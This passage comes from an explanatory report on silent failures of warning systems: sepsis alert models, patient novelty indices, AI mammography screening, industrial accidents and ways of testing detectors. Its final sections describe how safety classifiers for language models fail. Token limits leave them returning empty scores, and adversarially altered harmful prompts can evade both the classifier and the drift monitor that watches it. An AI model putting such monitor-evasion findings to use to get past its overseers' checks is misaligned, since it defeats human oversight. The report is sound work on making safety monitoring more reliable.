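The 60% also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable at that stage. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as unflagged lowers Michigan's sensitivity to about 42%, though some were probably so ill on arrival that an alert would have added nothing.

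Sensitivity also varied with age. At the Boston hospitals, the model flagged only 19 of the 54 sepsis cases among people under 34 (35%), compared with 67% of cases among people over 69. A doctor who relied on the overall figure of 62% would be too reassured by the absence of an alert in a young patient. However, sepsis is rare at that age, so a young patient without an alert still had only about a 0.5% chance of having it.

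The number of misses also depends on the definition of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a US health system. One definition yielded 5,832 cases and another yielded 2,366. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition, even though its scores were the same each time.

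The second version still produces many alerts. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. They recommend muting repeat alerts for a time. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC of the individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. Patients who develop sepsis often have false alarms earlier in their stay, and the mute that follows a false alarm can suppress a later, correct alert. Staff in a hospital that mutes alerts therefore need to know whether a patient has no alert because the score is low or because somebody dismissed an earlier one.

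### Patient monitors with a novelty index

Epic's developers trained their model on patients who did and didn't develop sepsis. A bedside monitor can instead use a model of normal readings and warn about unusual ones, which makes it a novelty detector in the strict sense. Lionel Tarassenko and colleagues at the University of Oxford developed such a system, BioSign, later sold as Visensia. According to NICE, which advises the health service in England, the system combines heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, oxygen saturation and breathing rate into one number.

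The method starts with readings from a sample of patients and estimates how densely they cluster around each possible combination, *x*. This gives a probability density p(x), and the novelty index is

index = −log p(x)

so a rare combination gets a high score. Suppose, to simplify, that four vital signs vary independently and each follows a bell-shaped curve. The index then rises with the sum of their squared distances from average, measured in standard deviations. If the limit is a sum of 9, one sign has to be three standard deviations from average to cross it alone, but four signs cross it together at one and a half each. The index can therefore pick up a patient whose signs have all drifted a little, before a separate alarm on any one of them would sound.

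The disadvantage is more false alarms. In this simplified model, about 6% of normal readings cross the limit, compared with about 1% if each sign had its own limit of three standard deviations. For a patient measured every minute, 6% is nearly 90 readings a day.

According to *Comparing Continuous with Periodic Vital Sign Scoring for Clinical Deterioration*, a value of 3 or more on the commercial index predicts critical instability within six hours. The software smooths out extreme measurements that look like sensor faults and can run on three vital signs if a fourth is missing. These features reduce nuisance alarms and gaps in monitoring, but they could hide a real problem, for instance if the missing sign is the one that has changed.

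The same paper describes a hospital whose manual warning score includes extra oxygen and level of consciousness, which the index leaves out. A patient who needs more and more oxygen to keep a normal saturation could have a stable index score but look unstable to the nurse.

The main evidence of benefit that NICE cites is a before-and-after study at one hospital by Hravnak and colleagues (2011). According to NICE's summary, the study ran in three consecutive phases of 8, 16 and 8 weeks. It examined whether nurses' responses to the index were linked to less instability. Patients monitored with the index spent less time unstable on average and had fewer episodes of serious, persistent instability. But NICE cautions that changes in how staff managed patients may have influenced the results. The study had no concurrent control group, so it can't separate the effect of the index from that of anything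 else that changed on the ward. The two results also don't give a miss rate, because patients could spend less time unstable on average even if the index missed some of them entirely.

Staff are more likely to notice a miss here than with the sepsis model, because they can compare the index with the vital signs behind it, but they have to look at those signs. NICE's *Technology overview* describes a central display that sorts patients by alert status and then by index, and shows a patient's vital signs when staff select that patient. Staff can also set it to show only the index and alert status. A deteriorating patient whom the index has missed will then be near the bottom of the list, with nothing on the screen to prompt a closer look.

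### Computer-aided mammography

Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared hundreds of thousands of American screening mammograms that radiologists had read with or without an older type of computer-aided detection. Accuracy was no better with the tool. Radiologists who read some mammograms with the tool and some without it had lower sensitivity when they used it, as one would expect if they were less likely to recall women when the tool marked nothing. But the tool was not assigned at random, so the women or the clinics may have differed. The comparison also could not show whether the tool had marked the cancers that the radiologists missed.

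MASAI, a Swedish trial of a newer AI system, randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group.

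The final results concern *interval cancers*, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cancers against 93. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20% and narrowly did so, but they did not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

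Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, and little came from having fewer interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without. That is about 75 extra cancers, compared with only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have come to light within two years. Some may never have caused harm, but the expert panel thinks the trial points to a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

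This is the strongest evidence so far that people can rely on a detector to decide where to spend their attention without missing more cases, but it applies only to the procedure as a whole. The trial did not compare one reader with two at the same AI score, and it can't show whether radiologists read low-scoring mammograms less carefully, as the reader experiments described earlier suggest they would. If they did, the extra help on other mammograms made up for it.

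That risk lies in the low scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* found that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers detected at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rules, the other 55% of interval cancers would have had one reader instead of two. A newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, but still to only 44.5% of the interval cancers, which they had missed.

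Many interval cancers are not misses, since some grow after screening and others are invisible on a mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs in only 37 (31%).

MASAI took almost five years from the first participant to the final results. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, could compare the cancers found at screening but not the missed ones, which had yet to appear. No radiologist could have spotted the difference in interval cancers from their own cases, because someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would have about eight with AI and nine without, and might not hear of some until two years later.

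### Separating the tool's misses from the staff's

In the earlier formula's terms, the sepsis validations measure *s*, the tool's sensitivity, while MASAI compares *M*, the combined miss rate, with the miss rate for people working without AI. Neither measures *q*, the share of unflagged problems that people miss. A doctor who ignored the model may have promptly treated a septic patient who had no alert. A woman with an interval cancer may have had a low AI score, or a high one that two radiologists overruled.

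When staff can see the alerts, their reactions can also distort the count of sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. If staff are reassured by the absence of an alert and nobody tests or treats a patient with sepsis, that patient is never recorded as a case, and the miss rate excludes the worst omission errors. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a doubtful case, which then counts as a correct alert. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, which makes a large distortion less likely. Hiding the scores from staff, as in the Boston study, prevents both effects but also makes it impossible to observe reliance on them.

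Deaths are harder to miscount, but comparing death rates before and after a hospital adopts a tool can still mislead. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on Epic's model. The researchers identified sepsis from billing codes. The alerts may have led doctors to record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if no one's treatment improved.

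*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions* describes two designs that come closer to isolating the effect of showing an alert. In one, the stepped-wedge trial, sites switch the alerts on in a random order. One such trial of septic shock alerts found almost no difference in early treatment (39.0% against 38.9%). As in the mammography trial described earlier, an average near zero could hide a benefit to flagged patients and harm to unflagged ones.

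The other design, regression discontinuity, compares patients just above the warning threshold with those just below it, who should be about equally ill. In a study of a different Epic model, an alert prompted a nurse and a doctor to discuss the patient together. The share of patients who needed an escalation of care was 10.4 percentage points lower just above the threshold than just below it. This is good evidence that the alert changed patients' outcomes. But the difference may reflect both benefit to patients above the threshold and harm to those below it, whom staff may have watched less closely than they would have without the tool.

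A stepped-wedge trial could separate the two if the model scored every patient throughout, even while alerts were hidden. Among septic patients the model had not flagged, researchers would compare the wait for treatment with alerts visible and with alerts hidden. Any extra delay would come from staff relying on the absence of an alert. Reviewers would also have to read a sample of other unflagged patients' records to find cases that nobody had treated. The three Boston-area hospitals had 399 unflagged cases in 11 weeks, so a trial could collect enough within months, even though it would need more patients because many share the same staff.

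## Accidents in which a warning system stayed silent

Hospital records can show how many patients a tool failed to flag, but they rarely show what the staff were looking at when it failed. Accident investigators use recorders, logs and interviews to reconstruct a single failure in detail. Most of the warning systems in the accidents below were ordinary alarms rather than novelty scores, but their users, like users of novelty scores, could not tell whether silence meant that nothing was wrong or that the system had failed.

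### The Royal Majesty, 1995

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995. It ran aground at 22:25 the next day, about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island and 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, traced the accident to an antenna cable. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable disconnected and the ship's GPS receiver lost its signal. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and compass heading without allowing for wind or current. Wind and sea then pushed the ship west at an average of about half a knot.

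The receiver did give a warning. It chirped for one second, like a wristwatch, and showed "DR" and "SOL" in very small letters on a screen in the chart room, behind the officers' console. It also marked its data as invalid. But the autopilot came from another company, which had not programmed it to read that marker because its designers expected a receiver without a signal to send blank data or an unchanging position. The autopilot kept steering by the estimates, and the map on the radar screen showed the ship on its planned track.

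The officers relied on a different alarm, which sounded if the receiver's position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was estimating too, both positions came from the same compass and speed readings and agreed almost exactly, so the alarm stayed silent however far the ship drifted. The officers expected the alarm to sound when the GPS was wrong, and with some reason, because earlier GPS trouble had made the position jump about and had usually triggered it.

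Other evidence was available throughout the voyage. Loran-C, an older radio navigation system, showed the ship's true position when the ship ran aground. The officers plotted a position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart could not reveal a GPS error. An automatic log on the bridge recorded the same speed, 12.7 knots, from the second hour of the voyage until after the ship reached Boston. The depth alarm was set to 0 metres, which keeps it from sounding constantly in harbour. At its usual setting of 3 metres, it could have alerted the officers as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

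In the last few hours, the evidence that the ship was off course became more direct. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lane and assumed it was that buoy, but it was probably a different one, well to the west. The second officer never found the next buoy but told the captain he had seen it, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported high red lights, which were on Nantucket, and then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did not act on them.

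By then the ship had been navigating by estimated positions for about 33½ hours. The NTSB recommended that such systems compare independent position receivers and alert the crew when their readings differ, and that critical alarms keep sounding until somebody silences them. It also called for formal training, since the officers had learned the system on the job.

### The North American blackout, 2003

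On 14 August 2003, alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stalled while processing an alarm. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* puts the last valid alarm at 14:14. The main server running the software failed at 14:41. A backup server took over the software in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. The servers automatically paged the company's IT staff, who had restarted the main server by 15:08. Its diagnostics showed every expected process running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem. They did not check with the control room, and the alarm software was still frozen.

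Engineers can set up such a system to report when its own alarms fail, but FirstEnergy's had no such function. Its operators saw no new alarms, just as they would have if nothing were wrong. The rest of the system was still collecting accurate data, and they could have checked it display by display if they had known they needed to. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling while the pens drew a flat line at the last value received. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds sometimes took nearly a minute.

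People outside the control room noticed more than the operators did. At 14:32 a neighbouring company, AEP, called about a major line that had switched off and on again five minutes earlier. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. Between 15:05 and 15:42, three major lines shut down after touching overgrown trees. During that time, a nuclear plant and the regional grid coordinators also called about possible problems. An operator told the IT staff about the missing alarms at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm had appeared. According to The Register (2004), the blackout cut power to 50 million people in eight states and Canada, and the final report lists the "silent failure" of the alarms among the direct causes.

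The alarm failure was far from the only cause. After a power station shut down at 13:31, when the alarms still worked, FirstEnergy did not analyse whether its network could survive another loss. It had also let trees near its power lines grow too tall. The regional coordinator, MISO, did receive alarms about FirstEnergy's circuit breakers, but its staff had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the alarms.

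*Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, the task force's interim report, faulted FirstEnergy for having no procedures to keep operators aware of whether their monitoring tools were working. The final recommendations included mandatory reliability standards and better training and certification for operators (ACHR News, 2004).

### Spanair flight 5022, 2008

The McDonnell Douglas MD-82 airliner has a warning that should sound if the pilots push the throttles forward for take-off with the aircraft wrongly set up. On 20 August 2008, a Spanair MD-82 took off from Madrid without extending its flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wing that give extra lift at low speed. The warning did not sound. The aircraft stalled immediately after take-off and crashed, killing 154 of the 172 people on board.

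*Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft* (2011), by Spain's civil aviation investigators (CIAIAC), describes two attempts to depart. On the first, the flaps were at 11 degrees, but the crew turned back because a temperature probe read 104 °C. Its heater, which should run only in flight, was on. Mechanics disconnected the heater, as the rules allowed, and the crew started again. This time they skipped the flaps on the checklist, because at that point the captain asked the first officer to request permission to taxi. In the final check before take-off, the first officer read out "eleven", but neither pilot checked this against the instruments. The flaps had been at 0 degrees since the aircraft began to taxi, nearly ten minutes before it left the ground.

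Disconnecting the heater may also have hidden a clue that the flap lever was in the retracted position. The automatic throttle does not engage for take-off when the lever is in that position, and it did not engage this time. But the crew already expected the throttle not to work, because the heater's circuit breaker also supplied a panel that the throttle needs.

The overheated probe suggested an explanation for the silent warning, because the probe's heater and the warning get their ground-or-flight signal from the same relay. The relay's coil has power only on the ground, so a power failure makes the relay signal "flight", which turns the warning off. Something similar had happened the year before to an MD-83 that took off from Lanzarote with its flaps and slats retracted. In a separate report, CIAIAC found that an open circuit breaker had left that aircraft in flight mode since a maintenance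 check the previous night.

Tests of the Madrid relay did not confirm this explanation. Two of its contacts had fused at some point, which could explain the heater fault but would not have affected the warning. Flight data indicated that the relay had power. A break in the warning's own wiring would have silenced it just as a "flight" signal would. However, the fire had destroyed much of the wiring, and CIAIAC never established the cause.

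Crews checked the warning before the first flight of the day, so a fault that developed later could go unnoticed until the next morning. The probe had overheated six times in three days, but not before the first flight of any day. Euroresidentes' *Spanair did not apply routine safety checks on warning systems* reports that after a similar crash in Detroit in 1987, the manufacturer had recommended checking the warning before every flight. One of CIAIAC's 33 recommendations was that Boeing, the manufacturer's successor, study how the relay fails and specify how to maintain it.

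### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The equipment had not broken down. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly.

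According to Fortune (2018), Uber's self-driving system labelled the pedestrian first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and determined that emergency braking was needed only 1.3 seconds before impact. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had not programmed the software to recognise jaywalkers. The adult X-ray tool described earlier likewise had no category for a child's malformed blood vessels.

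The label "unknown object" is close to a novelty flag, but Uber's design relied on the person in the driver's seat to notice the danger and act. She was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. Uber had also turned off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking. A regular test alarm would have exposed the failure at FirstEnergy, but Uber's software could have passed such a test and still misclassified Herzberg.

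### Sorting the failures

| Kind of silent failure | Examples |
|---|---|
| The detector runs, but its output does not reflect the problem | The Royal Majesty's position alarm; Uber's object classifier |
| The detector stops or loses its signal, and the system treats this as normal | FirstEnergy's alarms; the autopilot that did not read the "invalid" marker; the take-off warning at Lanzarote |
| People switch off or ignore a working detector | The Royal Majesty's depth alarm; Volvo's collision warning; the alarms that MISO missed |

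The Royal Majesty appears in every row, and any one of its three safeguards could have prevented the grounding. Spanair's warning can't be placed confidently in any row, because its fault remains unknown. The table also can't show who was responsible. Someone on the Royal Majesty left the depth alarm at its harbour setting, but the designers could have made it return to 3 metres when the ship put to sea.

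### Users, designers and organisations

CSET sorts the causes of automation bias into three levels and illustrates each with a case. Its case for the user level is Tesla's driver assistance. Drivers often learn what the system can do by using it, and early success can make them overconfident. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote after a test drive that he had missed exits because he was busy with emails and calls.

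CSET compares the designs of Airbus aircraft, which block commands that would exceed safe limits, and Boeing aircraft, which warn pilots but let them proceed. Both designs have good safety records, but both have failed. Boeing did not adequately tell pilots about new software on the 737 Max, which contributed to two fatal crashes. On Air France flight 447, an Airbus that crashed in 2009, so many alerts went off that the pilots struggled to recognise a stall even though a stall warning was sounding.

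CSET compares two similar American missile defence systems. The US Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default for its Patriot system, and its training relied on drills. In 2003, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed three people in total. In some of these incidents the system was only semi-automatic, and a person had confirmed the wrong target. The Navy trained crews of its AEGIS system to make the decisions themselves. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people, after misreading a display that correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing. Training people to rely less on a system can therefore lead them to disregard it when it is right.

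The three levels overlap more than the cases suggest. CSET classes the Tesla case under users, but also quotes the US road safety regulator's conclusion that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. The Royal Majesty accident involved all three levels. The second officer lied about the buoy, the manufacturers disagreed about what an invalid position should look like, and the cruise line bought no formal training.

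### Hindsight and the charge of complacency

After an accident, investigators pick out the few clues that turned out to matter from everything else people were dealing with at the time. A reader who knows that the Royal Majesty will run aground can easily see what the red lights meant. When the second officer saw them, a detailed map showed the ship within 200 metres of its track, and the equipment had been reliable for more than three years. FirstEnergy's operator seems less careless for dismissing AEP's call given that the line had already switched back on, so an up-to-date display would have shown it in service.

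Hindsight can also affect how a report assigns responsibility. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the grid reliability council NERC, calls FirstEnergy's operators "complicit" because they did not recognise that the alarms had failed. But missing alarms are hard to notice without knowing how many to expect in an afternoon. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the Tempe crash and called it "a typical effect of automation complacency". If the effect is typical, a company can plan for it, and the NTSB listed Uber's failure to do so as a contributing cause.

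CIAIAC states that its investigation was not meant to establish blame, but its account of the causes focuses mostly on what the Spanair pilots failed to do and lists the failed warning as a contributing factor. COPAC's *Revisión Independiente Informe CIAIAC A-032/2008* (2012), a review by Spain's professional association of airline pilots, argues that parts of the report lead readers to misinterpret its conclusions. The association has an obvious interest in the matter. Still, this kind of warning exists because pilots sometimes forget to set the flaps, so the pilots' mistake cannot fully explain why the last safeguard failed.

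The number of people who made the same mistake can help separate carelessness from poor design. Three watch officers and the captain all failed to notice the "DR" on the Royal Majesty's receiver, although the officers knew what it meant, which suggests that the display was more at fault than any of them. The autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. The design does not excuse the second officer's false report about the buoy, since neither the display nor the manual required him to make it. But his conduct does not explain why his colleagues had already missed the fault for more than 30 hours.

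### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports are good evidence that a failure mechanism exists. Before the Royal Majesty ran aground, an engineer might have approved an alarm that compared two positions without realising that both could come from the same instruments. The well-documented grounding showed that this can happen in practice.

The reports contain much less information about how often such failures happen, because investigators usually begin with an accident. If the pilots at Lanzarote had extended the flaps, the take-off would have been normal and the disabled warning might have stayed unnoticed. CIAIAC did look beyond its own case and found 90 records at Boeing of probes heating on the ground, 72 of them traced to the relay. These records count faulty heaters rather than silent take-off warnings, and they are probably incomplete, since crews had logged only three of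 the six episodes on the Spanair aircraft.

Accident reports also leave out the accidents that a warning prevented. Suppose that pilots forget to set the flaps on one take-off in 100,000 and that the warning fails silently 1% of the time. In 100 million take-offs, pilots would forget the flaps 1,000 times, the warning would catch 990 of the errors, and ten aircraft would take off without flaps. Someone who read only the reports on those ten would find a silent warning in every one and could conclude that the system was useless.

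That calculation assumes the two failures coincide only by chance, but in Madrid they may have been connected. The aircraft returned to its stand because of the overheated probe, so the crew had to prepare for take-off again, and the second time they forgot the flaps. If the fault that heated the probe also disabled the warning, which CIAIAC could not establish, a single fault both made the pilots' mistake more likely and removed the protection against it.

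## Checking a detector before and after deployment

A check that exposes one kind of silent failure can miss another. A test alarm, for example, would have revealed the frozen software at FirstEnergy but not the faulty comparison on the Royal Majesty. Tests before deployment can find inputs that a detector fails to flag, and checks during use can find faults and changes that arise later.

### Holding out whole environments

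Developers often set aside a random part of their data for testing. If the data are images from five hospitals, a random split puts images from the same scanners in both parts, so the test can't show how the detector would perform at a sixth. They can instead keep one hospital's images out of development, test the detector on them, and repeat this for each hospital. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, divided medical data by hospital, period and age. They trained one model on patients aged 18 to 52, and its predictions of who would die within 14 days got clearly worse as they added patients from other age groups.

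Developers can hold out whole kinds of novelty in the same way. If they tuned a detector with knee X-rays, they need to test it on images they didn't use for tuning, such as children's chest X-rays. Hodge and colleagues add that independent testers should verify a model before anyone deploys it.

The best detector often changes from one environment to the next, so the number of held-out environments can matter more than the number of images. If a detector would fail at one hospital in five, there is a 51% chance that a test at three hospitals would include none where it fails, and an 11% chance with ten hospitals, however many images each supplied. Held-out tests also can't measure how well a detector catches a kind of novelty that nobody has collected examples of.

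### Setting the threshold and reporting errors

Developers should choose the threshold before they look at the test results. If they choose it afterwards, they can pick a value that happens to suit the test images, and the detector will probably do worse on new ones. They can set a false alarm rate using only familiar inputs, but these must resemble the inputs the detector will receive in use.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, shows how hard it can be to control a detector's false alarm rate. Leong monitored four safety classifiers, programs that rate the harmfulness of text sent to a language model, and raised an alarm when their scores changed. Leong set each alarm threshold using 50 runs of harmless text, aiming for false alarms in about 3% of such runs. The measured rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, perhaps because 50 runs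 are too few to precisely estimate a threshold that so few runs should cross. When the harmless text came from a wider mixture of sources, including creative writing and computer code, one monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting its threshold on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

A test report should give misses and false alarms separately for each environment and each kind of novelty, and identify the worst case. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a monitor for a model that inspects photographs of welds for the carmaker Renault. The monitor warns when a photograph is too dark, too bright or too blurred for the model to judge. LNE, a French testing laboratory, tested it on 11,000 images. It caught all the overly bright images, 99% of the dark ones and 96% of those with horizontal blur, but only 90% of those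 with vertical blur. A factory whose cameras shake up and down would be misled by the 96% average, because the monitor would miss more of its blurred images than that figure implies.

Between 68% and 79% of the monitor's warnings were correct, depending on the kind of fault. These figures would probably be lower in a factory where few photographs are degraded. The share of good photographs that the monitor flags would carry over better to a new site, but Kaakai and Raffi don't report it.

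They also recommend that a monitor share no dangerous failure with the model it watches. A novelty score that uses the model's own features may not meet this standard, because the detector cannot tell dogs from trucks if the model has not learned features that distinguish them. A rule that checks a patient's recorded age does not depend on those features.

Finally, developers should test people and the detector together. To estimate *q*, the share of unflagged problems that people miss, they need a test with enough unflagged problems. A detector with 90% sensitivity leaves only ten of every 100 problems unflagged. Developers can add more, as the 2004 mammography experiment did, but must then adjust the overall miss rate to account for them. Suppose the detector misses half of the problems in such a test, while people miss 5% of flagged problems and 60% of unflagged ones. People would miss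 32.5% of all problems in the test, but only 10.5% in use if the detector's true sensitivity is 90%. Even the adjusted figure may be too low, because people who often see the detector fail during the test may become more watchful than they would be in use.

### Heartbeats and invalid scores

A *heartbeat* is a message that a working detector sends at regular intervals. If the message does not arrive, a separate program alerts staff that the detector may have stopped. A server can keep running while its alarm software is frozen, as FirstEnergy's did, so a message from the server alone is not enough. A better check sends a test input through the whole system and confirms that a warning appears on the screen staff watch. It still can't show whether the detector would flag a problem less obvious than the test input.

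A second rule is to treat a missing or invalid score for any individual input as a warning. Leong found a recent example in reasoning models, which write out hidden working before they answer. Companies can use such a model to score text for harmfulness and limit its output to save money. The hidden working counts towards this limit, which is set in tokens (word fragments). With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid score for any of 100 prompts. With 500 tokens, each returned at least 99 valid scores and separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones perfectly. Leong has no data on how common a 16-token limit is.

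A less extreme limit could be harder to notice. The o3 model returned valid scores for half of the harmless prompts at a limit of 46 tokens, but needed 117 tokens for half of the harmful ones. At 80 tokens, only 13% of harmful prompts got a valid score, while Leong's fitted curve implies that more than 99% of harmless prompts would get one. A company that checked the monitor with a few ordinary prompts would conclude that it worked. The harmful prompts also had strings of characters added to fool a classifier, so their harmfulness may not explain the whole difference.

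The effect of an empty answer depends on the software that reads it. Leong's program recorded empty answers as the highest risk, which largely explains why 12 of 31 models at first seemed to rate every prompt as dangerous. A program that recorded them as safe would let through every attack that got no score. Leong recommends treating empty answers as failures. At a limit of 16 tokens, every prompt would then produce a warning, and staff would soon look for the cause. But the rule can't help when a detector returns a valid number unrelated to the problem.

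### Seeded tests in airport screening

Airports have used seeded tests on a large scale for many years. The idea is older, and *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, quotes a 1964 discussion of it for radar operators and industrial inspectors. Software called threat image projection adds an image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1–4% of bags. If the security officer presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was a projected image. The officer then examines the bag again without the added image.

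Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many tests it takes to tell good officers from poor ones. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences between them and not chance. If a set of tests has reliability r₁, a set *k* times as large has reliability

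r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

In the first half-year, 93 tests per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. Four times as many would give about 0.9, which is preferable if a poor score has consequences for the officer. By the last half-year, a reliability of 0.7 took 189 tests and 0.9 would have taken 728, more than any officer had completed. The average detection rate had risen, so officers' scores were bunched near the top. The officers may have become better at finding threats or learned to recognise the projected images, but the data can't separate these explanations. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images once the average detection rate approaches 90%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* also recommends a large, representative collection of threats.

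Buser and colleagues compared officers' scores on projected images with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers with higher scores also did better on the covert tests, but the officers caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected ones. Seeded tests can therefore rank people or show changes over time, but they can overstate how many real problems people catch. They can also cause omission errors, because an officer who reports a threat and learns that it was not a projected one may wrongly assume that the bag is safe.

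The airport tests measure people, but a hospital could use the same method to test a detector too. It could add children's X-rays to the images the detector screens, then record which ones the detector flagged and whether doctors questioned the model's answers on the others. Twenty images would nearly always be enough to distinguish a detector that catches 90% of such images from one that catches 30%, because the first would flag about 18 and the second about six. But the result would apply only to that kind of image, and staff would need a reliable way to keep the inserted images out of patients' records.

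### Tracking the distribution of scores

Software can also track whether the detector's scores have changed overall, without needing known problems or correct answers. Hodge and colleagues describe faults that could cause such a change, such as a blurred camera or a temperature reading in Celsius instead of Fahrenheit.

Leong used a sliding-window Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The monitor keeps the latest 100 or 200 scores and compares them with a fixed set from an earlier period. For every possible score *x*, it calculates the share of recent scores at or below *x*, F_recent(x), and the same share for the earlier scores, F_reference(x). The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

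D = max_x |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

If 90% of the earlier scores were below 0.1 but only 60% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when D crosses its threshold.

Leong tested the monitor in 800 runs, covering four classifiers and five kinds of change. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 others, mostly harmful. The monitor raised an alarm in every run. In 694 runs (86.8%), the first alarm came after the switch and a matching run of harmless prompts produced no alarm. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of 40 prompts after the switch. The delay depended on the classifier and the change. Rephrased harmful requests took about 70 prompts to detect with Llama Guard 3 but 28 with DeBERTa, a smaller classifier.

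A switch from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones is a drastic change, and Leong notes that the experiment measured changes in scores, not losses of accuracy. In a simulation where only some of the prompts changed, the monitor raised an alarm in 80% of runs only when at least 20% of the prompts changed. Another method, CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a change in 4% of prompts after about 930 prompts. But in two runs on mixed harmless text, CUSUM raised false alarms almost constantly in one and rarely in the other.

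### Why a drift alarm can miss

A drift alarm is itself a detector, with its own threshold, false alarms and misses. Rare novelty is especially hard for it to detect. In the running example, 1% of inputs are novel, so however much their scores change, the expected gap between the two curves can't grow by more than 0.01. One of Leong's monitors needed a gap of 0.292 to raise an alarm, and a version with more reference scores still needed 0.187. A hospital's detector could therefore lose most of its sensitivity to novel images without such a monitor raising an alarm. The monitor would be more likely to detect a new scanner that affected every image.

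The monitor can also miss inputs because they fool the system it watches. Leong took 22 harmful prompts that an attack program had altered until DeBERTa rated them as safe. Most scored about 0.01, as harmless prompts do, and the monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. Every run used the same few prompts, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't give a reliable miss rate. The same problem arises with a novelty detector that gives unfamiliar images ordinary scores, because those scores won't change the distribution much.

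Automatic correction after an alarm can also fail without warning. When an alarm went off, Leong's system tried to adjust the classifier's answers to the new data. For each prompt, it returned a set of possible labels that was meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. To maintain this rate, the system gave more weight to earlier examples that resembled the new prompts. It found these examples by training a small program to tell old prompts from new ones.

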